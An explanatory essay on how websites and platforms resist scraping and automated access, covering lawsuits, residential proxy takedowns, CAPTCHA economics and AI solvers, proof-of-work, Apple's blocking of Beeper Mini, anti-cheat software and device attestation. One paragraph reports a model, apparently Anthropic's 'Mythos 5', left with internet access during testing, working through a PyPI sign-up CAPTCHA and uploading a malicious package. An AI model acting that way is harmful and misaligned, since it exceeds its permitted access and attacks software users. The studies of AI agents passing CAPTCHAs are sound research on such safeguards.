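American courts have mostly refused to treat copying public pages as hacking. The best-known case began in 2017, when LinkedIn told hiQ Labs, a small analytics company, to stop scraping its members' public profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019 and 2022, holding that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can open without a password. But hiQ lost in the end, although scrapers often cite the rulings as a victory. In November 2022 the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and a month later hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

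Contract claims have limits too. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that the terms of Facebook and Instagram didn't prohibit Bright Data, which sells scraping tools and residential proxies, from collecting public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the case the following month. In May 2024 another judge dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data as it then stood, partly because X was using state law to claim control over posts whose copyright belonged to its users. A platform therefore has a much better claim against a scraper that has logged in and accepted its terms than against one that reads only public pages.

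Reddit and Google have since tried using the anti-circumvention rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Reddit (2025) sued Perplexity, SerpApi and two proxy companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, over posts taken from Google's search results. Its complaint alleges that SerpApi and the proxy companies scraped almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also says that it used the digital equivalent of marked banknotes to trace its data through Google's results into Perplexity's answers. Seiden and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since Perplexity repeated made-up facts that only Google's crawler had accessed. Perplexity answered that buying scraped data doesn't break the law, and called the alleged chain of events a "daisy chain" (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026)).

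Google brought its own suit against SerpApi in December 2025, and the two cases have gone in different directions:

- On 20 July 2026 a judge in California dismissed all of Google's claims. PPC Land (2026) reports her finding that SearchGuard doesn't protect copyrighted work in the way the act requires. She gave Google 21 days to revise a narrow part of the case about copyrighted images in its information panels, according to Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*.
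- About two weeks later, a judge in New York let most of Reddit's case proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) says he accepted that CAPTCHAs and bot detection can count as access controls even when people can read the same pages freely. He dismissed Reddit's state-law claims, the legal news service Mealey's (2026) adds.

Both rulings concern barriers around Google's search results. They seem to differ in large part because Google hadn't shown that it owned the material behind the barrier or spoke for its owners, while the court found that Reddit had plausibly alleged copyright protection for its own and its users' content. Both are early trial court rulings, and an appeal could change either. Reddit's case continues without AWMProxy, which hasn't appeared in court, and Perplexity now also argues that the First Amendment protects it (ChatGPT Is Eating the World). There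 are no reports of a ruling on a revised complaint from Google.

### Cutting off the proxies

Lawsuits work slowly, and action against the suppliers of home internet addresses might hinder many scrapers at once. In January 2026 Google and several partners took legal action to seize the web domains used to manage IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks, and cut its pool of devices by millions, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* (2026). On 2 July Google, the FBI and others moved against NetNut, a second network, which Google believed to control at least two million devices. Google closed the accounts NetNut used to send commands and set Android to disable apps that contained its code.

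Google disrupted the IPIDEA proxy network mainly because hackers and spies were using it. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) reports that more than 550 groups of them used it in a single week. Scrapers can hide behind the same addresses, so anything that makes those addresses scarce should also make scraping more expensive.

The effect so far resembles what happened when spammers lost their banks. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed that when proxy companies lose devices, they buy capacity from competitors and resell it. It also found that many apparently separate brands already sell access to NetNut's devices. One network is therefore easy to replace, though the whole group of suppliers may not be. Google says it will have to act against several of them together. It has reported how many devices the networks lost, but not whether customers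 now pay more. A higher price is what would change a scraper's decision.

### Who pays and who loses access

Some large AI companies now pay for some material, while other scrapers carry on as before. Reddit has charged for access to its data since 2023 and has licensed it to Google and OpenAI, according to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies for allegedly using its content*. The Atlantic also has an agreement with OpenAI. Companies like Google and OpenAI are easy to identify and worth suing, and they need a dependable supply of data. TollBit estimates that scraping for a popular AI product probably costs tens of millions of dollars a year and still gives unreliable access, so buying a licence can make more sense. A small scraper using rented IP addresses has much less to fear from a lawsuit and less reason to buy a licence. Small publishers are in a weak position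 because few AI companies will negotiate with them individually.

Some platforms have also put material behind a login. X stopped showing most posts to logged-out visitors in 2023, and its owner, Elon Musk, blamed scraping. The court decisions encourage this, since a login gives the platform a technical barrier and a contract. A login also keeps out casual readers and search engines, so it suits a social network better than a newspaper that depends on visitors from Google.

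Sites are also using robots.txt to restrict bots. *terms.txt* reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the text in major training collections and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If AI companies obeyed these files, their models would have relatively more misinformation to learn from.

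Measures aimed at others also harm researchers and archives. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of top sites name AI crawlers in their bans, while another 27.2% ban all bots. A ban on all bots also covers crawlers run by academics and libraries, which are among the most likely to obey it. The university in Kim and colleagues' experiment avoided part of this problem by exempting eight bots by name, including ia_archiver, a crawler associated with the Internet Archive. Site owners who copy a standard ban may not think to add such exemptions.

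AI crawlers also burden the websites of libraries, archives and museums themselves. When the Engelberg Center interviewed staff at such institutions, some were embarrassed by their tools for understanding what was happening to their servers. Crawlers that download everything are particularly expensive for large collections. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, found that AI crawlers tend to request rarely read pages, which have to come from its main data centres because its regional servers keep copies only of popular pages.

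In August 2025 Reddit said it would limit the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages, to little more than Reddit's home page. Reddit said AI companies had been taking its posts from the archived copies. The Archive had not been selling the posts, but Reddit could not charge for access to them there. Scrapers can still try to collect posts directly from Reddit through residential proxies, but the limit may leave historians without a copy of discussions that are later deleted.

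## CAPTCHAs and the price of solving them

A site often can't tell whether a request from a home internet address comes from a scraper or from someone who lives there. It can respond with a CAPTCHA, a test that people should pass and software should fail. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) wanted to base the test on an unsolved problem in AI, much as cryptography relies on hard problems such as factoring large numbers. They called this a win-win situation, because either the test works or AI has advanced enough for a program to solve the problem.

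Websites need new tests as AI advances. By 2014, software could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, so designers had to move on to photographs and small logic games. Each new test has to be harder for software without being much harder for people, and such tests become more difficult to design as software improves.

### The market for human solvers

Spammers have got round CAPTCHAs with software and by paying people to solve them, and by 2010 paid workers dominated the market. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied this market by buying solutions from eight services and signing up as workers at two of the sites that supplied them. The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. Most gave the right answer 86–89% of the time, with a median wait of 14 seconds. Many workers seemed to be in China, India and other low-wage countries. They earned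 about $0.50 to $1 per 1,000, down from as much as $10 in 2007.

Software was less dependable than human workers. In 2008 a spamming program called Xrumer could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several popular forums, but most of the forums soon changed them. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a program to solve one type of CAPTCHA cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time. It would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers at $0.50 per 1,000 solutions, and the site could change its CAPTCHA long before then. The owner of one solving service had tried such programs and called them "a big waste of time". Human workers adapted more easily. When Microsoft introduced a puzzle based on telling cats from dogs, one service was selling solutions within five weeks, at twice its usual price.

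CAPTCHAs therefore made automated visits cost money but didn't prevent them. Motoyama and colleagues argued that a site should treat a CAPTCHA as a small charge and ask whether the attacker can still profit after paying it. A spammer who pays $1 per 1,000 solutions spends a tenth of a cent to open an email account. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that one spam message earns about a thousandth of a cent, so the account breaks even after roughly 100 messages. (It would take about 250 if revenue included only the spammer's commission from the Storm campaign instead of total sales.) A provider that doesn't recognise the spammer at sign-up can still make the account unprofitable by closing it before it breaks even.

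This also suggests saving more intrusive checks for visitors who behave suspiciously. Google asked for confirmation by text message only after a visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and done something suspicious, such as opening several accounts from one address. Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per 1,000 on the black market, became hard to find at any price.

### How people and software compare

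Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with those of the best bots they could find in earlier research.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Bots' time (seconds) | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
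| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. For distorted text, "accuracy" means how often participants agreed with each other, and agreement rose considerably when the researchers ignored capitalization. The bot results also came from separate studies that used different puzzles. Still, by 2023 it was hard to argue that these tests were easy for people and hard for software.

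Those bots were each built for one kind of puzzle. AI agents have to handle whatever puzzle a site shows them, and at first they did worse. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of puzzles across 20 modern types, and every AI model scored far lower. By early 2026, leading models passed some existing logic puzzles 80–100% of the time, according to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

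Performance still depends heavily on the puzzle and the page around it. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models on simulated pages with ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on clean pages, averaging 90%. It scored 79% when the page contained distracting material and 62% on harder versions of the puzzles. In another test, the page also checked whether the clicks and drags were a plausible way to reach the answer. Claude scored 24% with this check, down from 88% on the same kinds of puzzle without it. The best model with the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 45%.

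A CAPTCHA can delay even a very capable model. In 2026 Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its model Mythos 5 and accidentally left it with internet access. The model tried to plant malicious software in PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and needed an account there. *Anthropic Finds That Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHA* (Sizov, 2026) reports that the sign-up CAPTCHA took up hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the model spent so long on a simple set of shapes that the challenge expired. The model eventually uploaded the malicious package.

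### What a solution costs now

Automated CAPTCHA-solving services have joined human ones, and prices have fallen. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven services that charge $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 solutions. Each service passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which can show a grid of images, in all 100 attempts. Only two handled hCaptcha. On its harder puzzles, one passed every time and the other passed 58% of the time.

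Solving a puzzle with a general-purpose AI model can cost more than using a solving service. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that a 2025 system passed 60.7% of challenges across 26 types, at $2.40 per 100 and a median time of 21.8 seconds. That is nearly five times the highest price among the services. But *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that free models running on an ordinary computer had success rates of 43.5% and 58% on two kinds of reCAPTCHA image challenge. An evader with such a model needs about two attempts per success and pays no fee.

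Liu and colleagues tried to push the price back up with 27 new kinds of puzzle, using features such as shadows, reflections and moving dots. People solved 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, solved 5.9% at a total cost of $3,122, or at least $100 per success. Liu and colleagues concluded that attacking these puzzles would be financially ruinous.

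Their own results show a much cheaper attack. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of the puzzles for a total of $6.50, or roughly 40 cents per success if it attempted all 519 in the main set. A site could notice the 30 or so failures that precede each success, so the puzzles offer some protection, but that protection depends on the site counting failures as well as on the cost of computing. The researchers also chose puzzles that were difficult for Gemini 3 Flash, and a later model may not have the same weaknesses.

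Training can remove such weaknesses quickly. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that special training raised an openly available model's score from 39.3% to 84.2%, compared with GPT-5.4's 56.8% on the same test. In *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, Schneier (2026) quotes a study in which a simulated defender changed its images once a month for a year, and a solver that learned from use recovered every time. In 2010, a site could usually change its CAPTCHA before a new solving program had paid for itself. Sites will lose that advantage if solvers can retrain themselves cheaply.

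### Invisible scores

Many sites have stopped relying on puzzles, partly because they drive customers away. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing. It scores each visit from 0 to 1 based on the browser and how someone is using it. The site then decides how to use the score. It might block visits below 0.5 or ask for a further check. Cloudflare's Turnstile also works mostly in the background. Ousat and colleagues found one of four major CAPTCHA services on the landing pages of 35,786 popular sites, and 67% of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3.

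The solving services do much worse against such scores. Their success rates on reCAPTCHA v3 ranged from 0 to 63% and averaged 23%, probably because a service that solves the challenge elsewhere can't supply the history of the visitor's browser. But all six services that offered to solve Turnstile passed it every time.

On reCAPTCHA v3, the same AI agents scored 0.1 in a fresh browser and at least 0.7 in one that a person had used for a long time with an established Google account. Changing the AI model behind the agent did not affect whether it passed. The score seems to have depended on the browser's history and little on who was operating it. These tests used one group's websites and desktop Chrome, and Google can change its scoring at any time.

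Ousat and colleagues are mainly worried about attackers who prepare one trusted browser and use it many times. The attacker pays for the preparation only once, so the cost per visit falls as visits increase, although a platform can still limit what one account does. A local agent that shops for its user doesn't need this preparation, because it works in a browser that already has years of ordinary use. The one agent they tested as an extension in such a browser passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently.

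### Proof-of-work

A site can also require visitors to use computing time. Under proof-of-work, the site sends the browser a piece of text, and the browser must find a number that, when combined with the text and put through a scrambling function, gives a result starting with a certain number of zeros. The browser can only find it by trial and error. If the result must start with *k* binary zeros, the browser needs about 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts, so each extra zero doubles the work. The site can check the answer with a single calculation.

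*CAPoW* (2023) traces proof-of-work to a proposal by Dwork and colleagues for discouraging junk email, and notes that other researchers later argued it wouldn't work against spam. Websites have since begun using it. The puzzle doesn't test whether the visitor is human, and the visitor usually only has to wait. In *NGCaptcha* (2025), which combines proof-of-work with an image test, the calculation takes a browser one or two seconds.

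### One charge, two kinds of visitor

Suppose a page is worth a tenth of a cent to a company that scrapes ten million pages, and a completed purchase is worth 50 cents to an agent's developer, as in the earlier example. Both values are invented. The table assumes that the scraper faces the site's demand once per page and the agent faces it once per purchase, and that the scraper rents a processor for four cents an hour.

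| How the visitor meets the charge | Cost per visit | Share of a scraped page's value | Share of a purchase's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds of proof-of-work | 0.002 cents | 2% | 0.004% |
| Cheapest solving service | 0.01 cents | 10% | 0.02% |
| Most expensive solving service | 0.5 cents | 500% | 1% |
| General AI solver from 2025 | 2.4 cents | 2,400% | 4.8% |

At half a cent per page, the scraper would spend $50,000 to collect ten million pages worth $10,000, so it would give up or look for an easier site. The agent would spend half a cent and keep 49.5 cents. Even ten challenges during one purchase would take only a tenth of the original 50 cents. An agent can also ask its user to solve the puzzle, which a scraper can't do for ten million pages.

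To deter the agent, the charge would have to exceed 50 cents, 500 times the level that deters the scraper. Human shoppers would have to pay it too. At $8 an hour, roughly what Searles and colleagues paid their participants, 50 cents is nearly four minutes of a person's time.

Proof-of-work looks weak even against the scraper. At two seconds per page, ten million pages would take one processor 231 days, but renting that much computing costs only about $220. A site could require more work, but a customer with an old phone would notice the increase long before a company with rented servers did.

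### The burden on people

Ordinary CAPTCHAs already cost human visitors more than they cost bot operators. People spent 18–32 seconds on hCaptcha, which is worth 4–7 cents at $8 an hour. That is at least eight times what the most expensive solving service charges per CAPTCHA.

Some people leave rather than solve a CAPTCHA. In a separate study of 574 people by Searles and colleagues, 30% dropped out before finishing. People were more than twice as likely to drop out when the CAPTCHAs were part of creating an account as when they were told that the task was to solve CAPTCHAs. These were paid volunteers facing a series of puzzles, so a shop that shows one CAPTCHA should lose a smaller share. If one in ten of the 9,900 people wrongly flagged by the detector in the earlier example left at the CAPTCHA, the shop would still lose 990 visits.

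The burden is also uneven. Solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old. CAPTCHAs can shut out disabled people completely. A blind visitor can't pick out images, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may be especially hard on people with disabilities. Their new puzzles are all visual, which makes the problem worse unless a site offers another way in. Many sites offer an audio version, but Ousat and colleagues cite research in which ordinary speech recognition software solved audio challenges. Disabled customers may also have a particularly good reason to use an agent, and a CAPTCHA meant to stop agents could then keep them from using the site either on their own or through an agent.

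Invisible scores and proof-of-work spare most people the puzzle, but some versions still show one when the background check is inconclusive. This presumably happens more often to people who clear their cookies or use an unusual browser.

### What a small charge can still do

CAPTCHAs can still be useful. Motoyama and colleagues thought that a CAPTCHA alone might protect an obscure blog, where a spam comment earns almost nothing. Free solving software weakens that argument, but someone still has to set it up and run it. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that Anubis, a proof-of-work tool, stopped simple scrapers that download pages without a full browser. Those scrapers couldn't run the script that does the calculation, so the amount of computation it required hardly mattered. Their user-agent strings also identified them as scrapers, which probably helped Anubis.

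That may be enough for a small archive whose servers are overloaded by crude crawlers. A shop that wants to keep out AI agents has a harder task, because an agent already runs a full browser and makes few visits, each worth far more than the charge. A visit is also worth far more than the charge to someone who buys scarce concert tickets to resell. *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) warns that CAPTCHAs may fail when an attack earns much more than it costs to pay human solvers. Even at half a cent per solution, a $50 profit on one ticket would cover 10,000 solutions.

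## Blocking that relies on the user's device

A CAPTCHA tests the visitor, who can pay somebody else to take the test. A platform can instead demand evidence about the connecting device, which is harder to outsource. Apple and the makers of online games have taken this approach much further than websites have.

### Beeper Mini

Apple's messaging service, iMessage, encrypts messages between Apple devices. In 2023, messages from an iPhone to an Android phone still went as unencrypted texts, and Apple offered no iMessage app for Android. On 5 December that year, a small company called Beeper released one, Beeper Mini, which connected to Apple's servers as if it were an Apple device. Beeper (2023) reports that more than 100,000 people downloaded it in the first 48 hours.

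Apple blocked the app three days later, along with Beeper Cloud, an older Beeper product that reached iMessage in a similar way.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Apple blocks both apps |
| 9 December | Beeper restores Beeper Cloud; Apple confirms the block |
| 11 December | Beeper restores Beeper Mini, but only for people who sign in with an Apple account, and stops charging for it |
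| 13 December | Apple blocks some users again |
| 14 December | Beeper has a workaround |
| 18 December | 60% of Beeper's users have no access to iMessage |
| About 21 December | Beeper releases its last fix, which requires a Mac or an old iPhone |
| 29 January 2024 | Beeper stops accepting new iMessage connections |

Some of these dates come from Beeper's posts. The others come from Gurman's *Apple says it shut down the Beeper Mini app* (2023), Android Authority (2023), and two Android Central articles, *Beeper Mini is down for some after Apple vowed to protect iMessage* and *Beeper drops iMessage integration after Apple bans linked Macs*.

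When someone signs in to iMessage, Apple's servers check for registration data that identifies a real Apple device. Beeper had been supplying this from its own Macs, so thousands of users shared the same data, which Beeper admitted made them an easy target. Its last fix used data from the customer's own Mac, a friend's Mac or an old iPhone with modified software. In Beeper's tests, 10–20 people could safely share one Mac's data. Beeper also proposed to rent out old iPhones, or sell them for about $30–50.

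This defeated much of the app's purpose, which was to let people use iMessage without an Apple device, because they now needed one to connect. By late January only 3,500 customers were using the new connection, according to 9to5Google. Evasion was still possible, but Apple had made it more trouble than most people thought iMessage was worth.

The fix also moved the risk from Beeper to its customers. Thirty of the 3,500 found that Apple had barred their Macs from iMessage, and Apple's support staff told them the reason was "spam". Apple lifted the bans two days after a *New York Times* reporter asked about them, but Beeper closed the connection to new users anyway.

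Beeper had already given up the contest in December. Beeper's *Moving Forward* explains that each outage damaged its credibility and that it couldn't win "a cat-and-mouse game with the largest company on earth". Someone who misses a day of messages may not trust the app again, whereas a scraper that fails today can try again tomorrow. Frequent temporary blocks were therefore enough for Apple.

### The argument over Apple's motives

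Apple said Beeper used "fake credentials" and exposed people to spam, phishing and leaks of information about their messages. Beeper answered that the registration data came from real Macs, and that its app encrypted conversations that Apple was sending as unencrypted text messages. It offered to let an outside firm inspect its code. It also offered to mark each message from Beeper Mini so that Apple could filter it out, which is roughly the disclosure Amazon wanted from Perplexity. Beeper said Apple never replied to it directly.

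Gruber (2023), who writes about Apple, objected that Beeper was claiming a right to use Apple's servers for free. The complaint is fair, since Beeper had been charging for its app, although it later offered to cover the cost. But cost doesn't seem to have been Apple's main concern. The US Justice Department (2024) quotes a 2016 email from an Apple executive saying that "moving iMessage to Android will hurt us more than help us".

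By 18 December, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Mike Lee and Representatives Jerry Nadler and Ken Buck had asked the Justice Department to investigate Apple. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Ask DOJ to Probe Apple for Shuttering iMessage Apps* (2023), they warned that Apple's actions would "discourage future innovation and investment in interoperable messaging services". When the department sued Apple for monopolising smartphones in March 2024, its complaint included a paragraph about Apple blocking "a third-party developer" that had offered encrypted messaging with Android. The complaint didn't name Beeper, which had by then stopped trying to get around Apple's blocks.

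### Anti-cheat software

Cheaters in online shooting games usually run a program that shows them opponents through walls or aims their guns for them. They control the computer, as the user of an ad blocker does, but in games the platform's software often has the greater privileges.

Many game companies run their anti-cheat software in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect every other program. Microsoft signs this software but not the cheats. Vanguard, the anti-cheat software for Riot's game Valorant, loads when the computer starts and keeps running even when nobody is playing. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) finds kernel software the most effective defence against several kinds of cheat, but compares its privileges to those of a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the system.

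*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured what these privileges achieve. The researchers ran 14 tests, each imitating part of a cheat, against 11 popular shooting games. They ranked the games by how many tests each game's defences stopped and how severely those defences responded. They then compared the ranking with prices on 21 sites that sell cheats, where most monthly subscriptions cost between $10 and $240.

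Cheats cost more for games with stronger defences (correlation 0.948), while a game's popularity was barely correlated with the price (−0.101). Cheats for strongly defended games were also unavailable more often. Over 37 days, the average cheat was available 50% of the time for Valorant, which ranked first for defence, and 98% of the time for Battlefield 1, which ranked last.

The study has a small sample of eleven games, takes its availability figures from the sellers' own status pages, and doesn't count how many players cheat. Still, it is good evidence both that control of the device raises *c*, the cost of an attempt, and that it doesn't achieve exclusion, since even Valorant had at least one cheat that stayed available throughout.

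Measures other than kernel access also help. Overwatch 2 doesn't use kernel software, but it ranked above two games that do. It bans accounts for lighter offences and requires a new phone number for each account, so a banned player has to pay to return.

Lawsuits have been less effective. After the games company Bungie sued several cheat sellers, all but one stopped offering cheats for its game Destiny 2, but they kept selling cheats for other games.

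Collins and colleagues estimated that 80 cheat sites in Europe and North America earned $12.8–73.2 million a year. TechSpot's *Activision says the global video game cheat market could be worth* (2026) gives a far larger estimate for the whole cheat economy, $5.1–13.8 billion. Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, took that estimate from a threat intelligence firm. It covers more kinds of seller and more countries, but that doesn't seem enough to explain a gap of roughly 70 times or more. On either estimate, the market for cheats is still large after years of kernel anti-cheat software.

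### Cheating with hardware

Some cheaters now use devices that plug into the computer and read the game's memory without going through the processor or Windows. Modern computers have a component that is supposed to check which devices may access the memory. Mohamed, a member of Riot's anti-cheat team, explained in December 2025 that some motherboards reported this protection as active when it hadn't started properly, so a cheat could get in during the first seconds after the computer was switched on. Four large manufacturers released fixes.

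An update to Vanguard in May 2026 then blocked most cheating devices of a common type. PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026) quotes Riot congratulating the devices' owners on their "brand new $6k paperweight". *Riot responds to cheating claims about Vanguard blocking DMA devices* (Boukneter, 2026) reports that Riot soon had to answer claims that it was damaging people's hardware.

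Honest players can lose access too. Riot can lock a player out until they update their motherboard, which Mohamed says doesn't necessarily mean that Riot suspects them, only that their computer is set up too much like a cheater's. In October 2026, a Valorant player claimed to have inherited a ban by buying a used processor, but Riot's head of anti-cheat disputed parts of the story (Litchfield, 2026, *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*).

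Activision uses attestation, a signed statement from a device or its maker that the device and its software are genuine. A security chip in the player's computer records what loaded at startup, and Microsoft's servers check the record, so Activision doesn't have to trust what the computer reports about itself. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) announced that PC players who fail the check, and anyone who teams up with them, can play only one restricted mode in each of two games.

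The check can fail honest players and pass cheaters. Activision acknowledges that faulty firmware can make an honest player's computer fail, and KitGuru's *TPM 2.0 requirements are causing major issues for Call of Duty* describes players who were locked out although they had turned on the required features. Some people have also claimed that cheaters could bypass the check, but Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, according to Techopedia.

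Even a flawless version of the check would miss devices, sold in ordinary shops, that adjust a player's button presses and aim before they reach the game, because these devices don't change the computer's software. Activision uses kernel software and attestation, but it still had to look for play that "goes beyond normal human abilities" and punish accounts. It says that nearly two-thirds of the players it temporarily banned came back without the device.

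### Attestation for websites

In 2023, Google engineers proposed a similar system for the web, called Web Environment Integrity. A website would ask the browser for an attestation, which is a signed statement about the device and its software. The browser would get this from an attester, such as Google's Play service on an Android phone. The website could then check the signature and decide how far to trust the visitor. The engineers wanted to help sites detect fake accounts, cheating in web games and ad views by bots.

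The proposal drew fierce criticism that July. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, formally opposed it, and the makers of Brave and Vivaldi objected too. They mainly feared that websites would turn away any browser or operating system that the large attesters didn't recognise. A new browser would then need its competitors' approval, and someone who had built their own version of Linux might be unable to use those sites. Critics also expected sites to use attestation against ad blockers. The engineers said they did not intend to interfere with extensions, but Google had already angered ad blocker developers with Manifest V3.

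To address the first objection, the engineers considered making browsers withhold the attestation from a small share of visits, so that a site that insisted on it would lose real customers. This would have protected unusual browsers, but only by making the attestation less useful for blocking, and nothing guaranteed that Google would keep the safeguard. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 but kept a narrower version for audio and video embedded in Android apps.

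Apple had introduced a more modest scheme, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. It works in four steps:

1. A website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, asks the device for a token.
2. The device asks Apple, which checks that the hardware is genuine, that the Apple account is in good standing and that the device isn't requesting tokens unusually fast.
3. Apple passes the request to a separate issuer, which signs the token without being able to read it.
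4. The device gives the signed token to the website.

Apple knows which device asked for a token but not which site it was visiting, and the site learns only that someone trustworthy has vouched for the device. Sites mostly use the token to let people skip a CAPTCHA, and visitors without a token get the CAPTCHA. That is probably why the scheme caused much less of an outcry. It also means that the scheme doesn't keep out anyone who can solve a CAPTCHA or pay to have one solved.

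### What a genuine device proves about an agent

A website could make scraping less profitable by requiring attestation. Suppose that a scraper buys used phones for $40 each, that each page is worth a tenth of a cent, as in the earlier example, and that every page requires a token. The scraper recovers the price of a phone after 40,000 pages. If the attester allows each device 100 tokens a day, that takes 400 days, not counting the cost of electricity and broken phones.

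The same phone would pay for itself after 80 purchases if each were worth 50 cents to an agent's developer. A developer that runs agents in the cloud might be able to afford that, and Beeper's experience suggests that several users can sometimes share one device.

A local agent doesn't need the phone. If a customer runs Comet on a genuine Mac with an Apple account in good standing, an attestation of the Mac would be true but wouldn't show whether the customer or the assistant was choosing the products. Attestation would therefore give developers a reason besides the Ninth Circuit's ruling to choose local agents.

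To show that a person is in charge, the attestation would have to cover every way software can operate a browser. The operating system would need to certify the browser and its extensions. It would also have to block, or report to the website, any other program that reads the screen or clicks on the user's behalf, including remote-control software. Even that wouldn't stop a plug-in device that behaves like a mouse, so mice and keyboards would need their own signatures.

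A shop could more easily ask for a fingerprint or face scan at checkout. This would show that the customer approved the order, which would help against the hijacked agents that Amazon worries about. But it wouldn't keep agents out, since people who send an agent shopping will usually approve what it found.

Apple, Google and Microsoft would hold most of this control, because they make the operating systems. All three also offer AI assistants. Each would be deciding whether a competitor's agent counted as legitimate software, and could certify its own assistant while reporting Comet as forbidden automation. Apple was in a similar position with Beeper, when it judged the security of an app that threatened its phone sales. A rule that attesters must treat all agents alike might help, but someone would have to enforce it against companies that can nearly always cite a security reason. (Web Bot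 Auth is no substitute, because signing is voluntary.)

This kind of blocking would probably hurt disabled people most. Screen readers, voice control and switches for people who can't use a mouse rely on the same operating system features that let an agent read a page and press its buttons. The operating system's developer could approve known accessibility products, but a small company might wait months for approval, and a blind customer's shopping agent may itself be an accessibility product. Reporting such software to websites would also harm privacy. An attestation can hide a person's name, as Apple's tokens do, but one that reported a screen reader would still disclose a disability to every shop that requested it.

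Video game players accept intrusive anti-cheat software because other people's cheating spoils their games. Shoppers have no comparable reason to accept such software, since another customer's agent rarely harms them, except perhaps by buying scarce goods such as concert tickets. A shop that demanded this much control over its customers' computers would be asking them to give up software they had chosen, and some would buy elsewhere.

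## Bank data aggregators and the move to agreed access

Budgeting apps are the closest precedent for an AI agent that a customer invites in. Apps such as Mint showed people all their bank accounts and cards in one place. In the early years, most banks had no official way to supply this data, so customers typed their banking passwords into the app. An aggregator, a company that gathers account data for many apps, then logged in with those passwords and copied the figures off the page, a practice known as screen scraping.

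The bank received the correct password from a computer that wasn't the customer's, much as Amazon does when Muse signs in to a shopper's account from Meta's servers. The aggregator's software could also do anything the customer could, including moving money, although a budgeting app only needs to read account data.

### From passwords to official connections

In November 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had interrupted some of this traffic, citing security and the load on their servers. The interruptions didn't last. A bank could block the network addresses it had linked to an aggregator, but the aggregator could log in from others. Customers whose budgets had stopped updating complained to the bank as well as to the app.

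JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote in his April 2016 letter to shareholders that aggregators took far more data than they needed, often for years after the customer had stopped using the app. He also warned that customers who had handed over a password might have to bear the loss if someone at the aggregator used it to steal from them. But that autumn Richard Cordray, who then ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer finance, said he was "gravely concerned" by reports of banks limiting customers' access to their own data.

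The two sides gradually settled on APIs, which are official connections for software. In January 2017 JPMorgan agreed to supply data this way to Intuit, which owned Mint. With a typical banking API, the app sends the customer to the bank's page to sign in and choose which accounts to share. The bank then gives the aggregator a token, a long string of characters that grants limited access. The aggregator never sees the password, the bank can restrict the token to reading data, and the customer can cancel the token without changing the password.

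Agreed access was also more reliable for aggregators, because a scraper breaks whenever a bank redesigns its page or starts asking for a code by text message. This reliability probably did more to move aggregators to agreed access than the blocks of 2015. Those blocks showed aggregators that password access was unreliable, but they had no better alternative until the banks built one.

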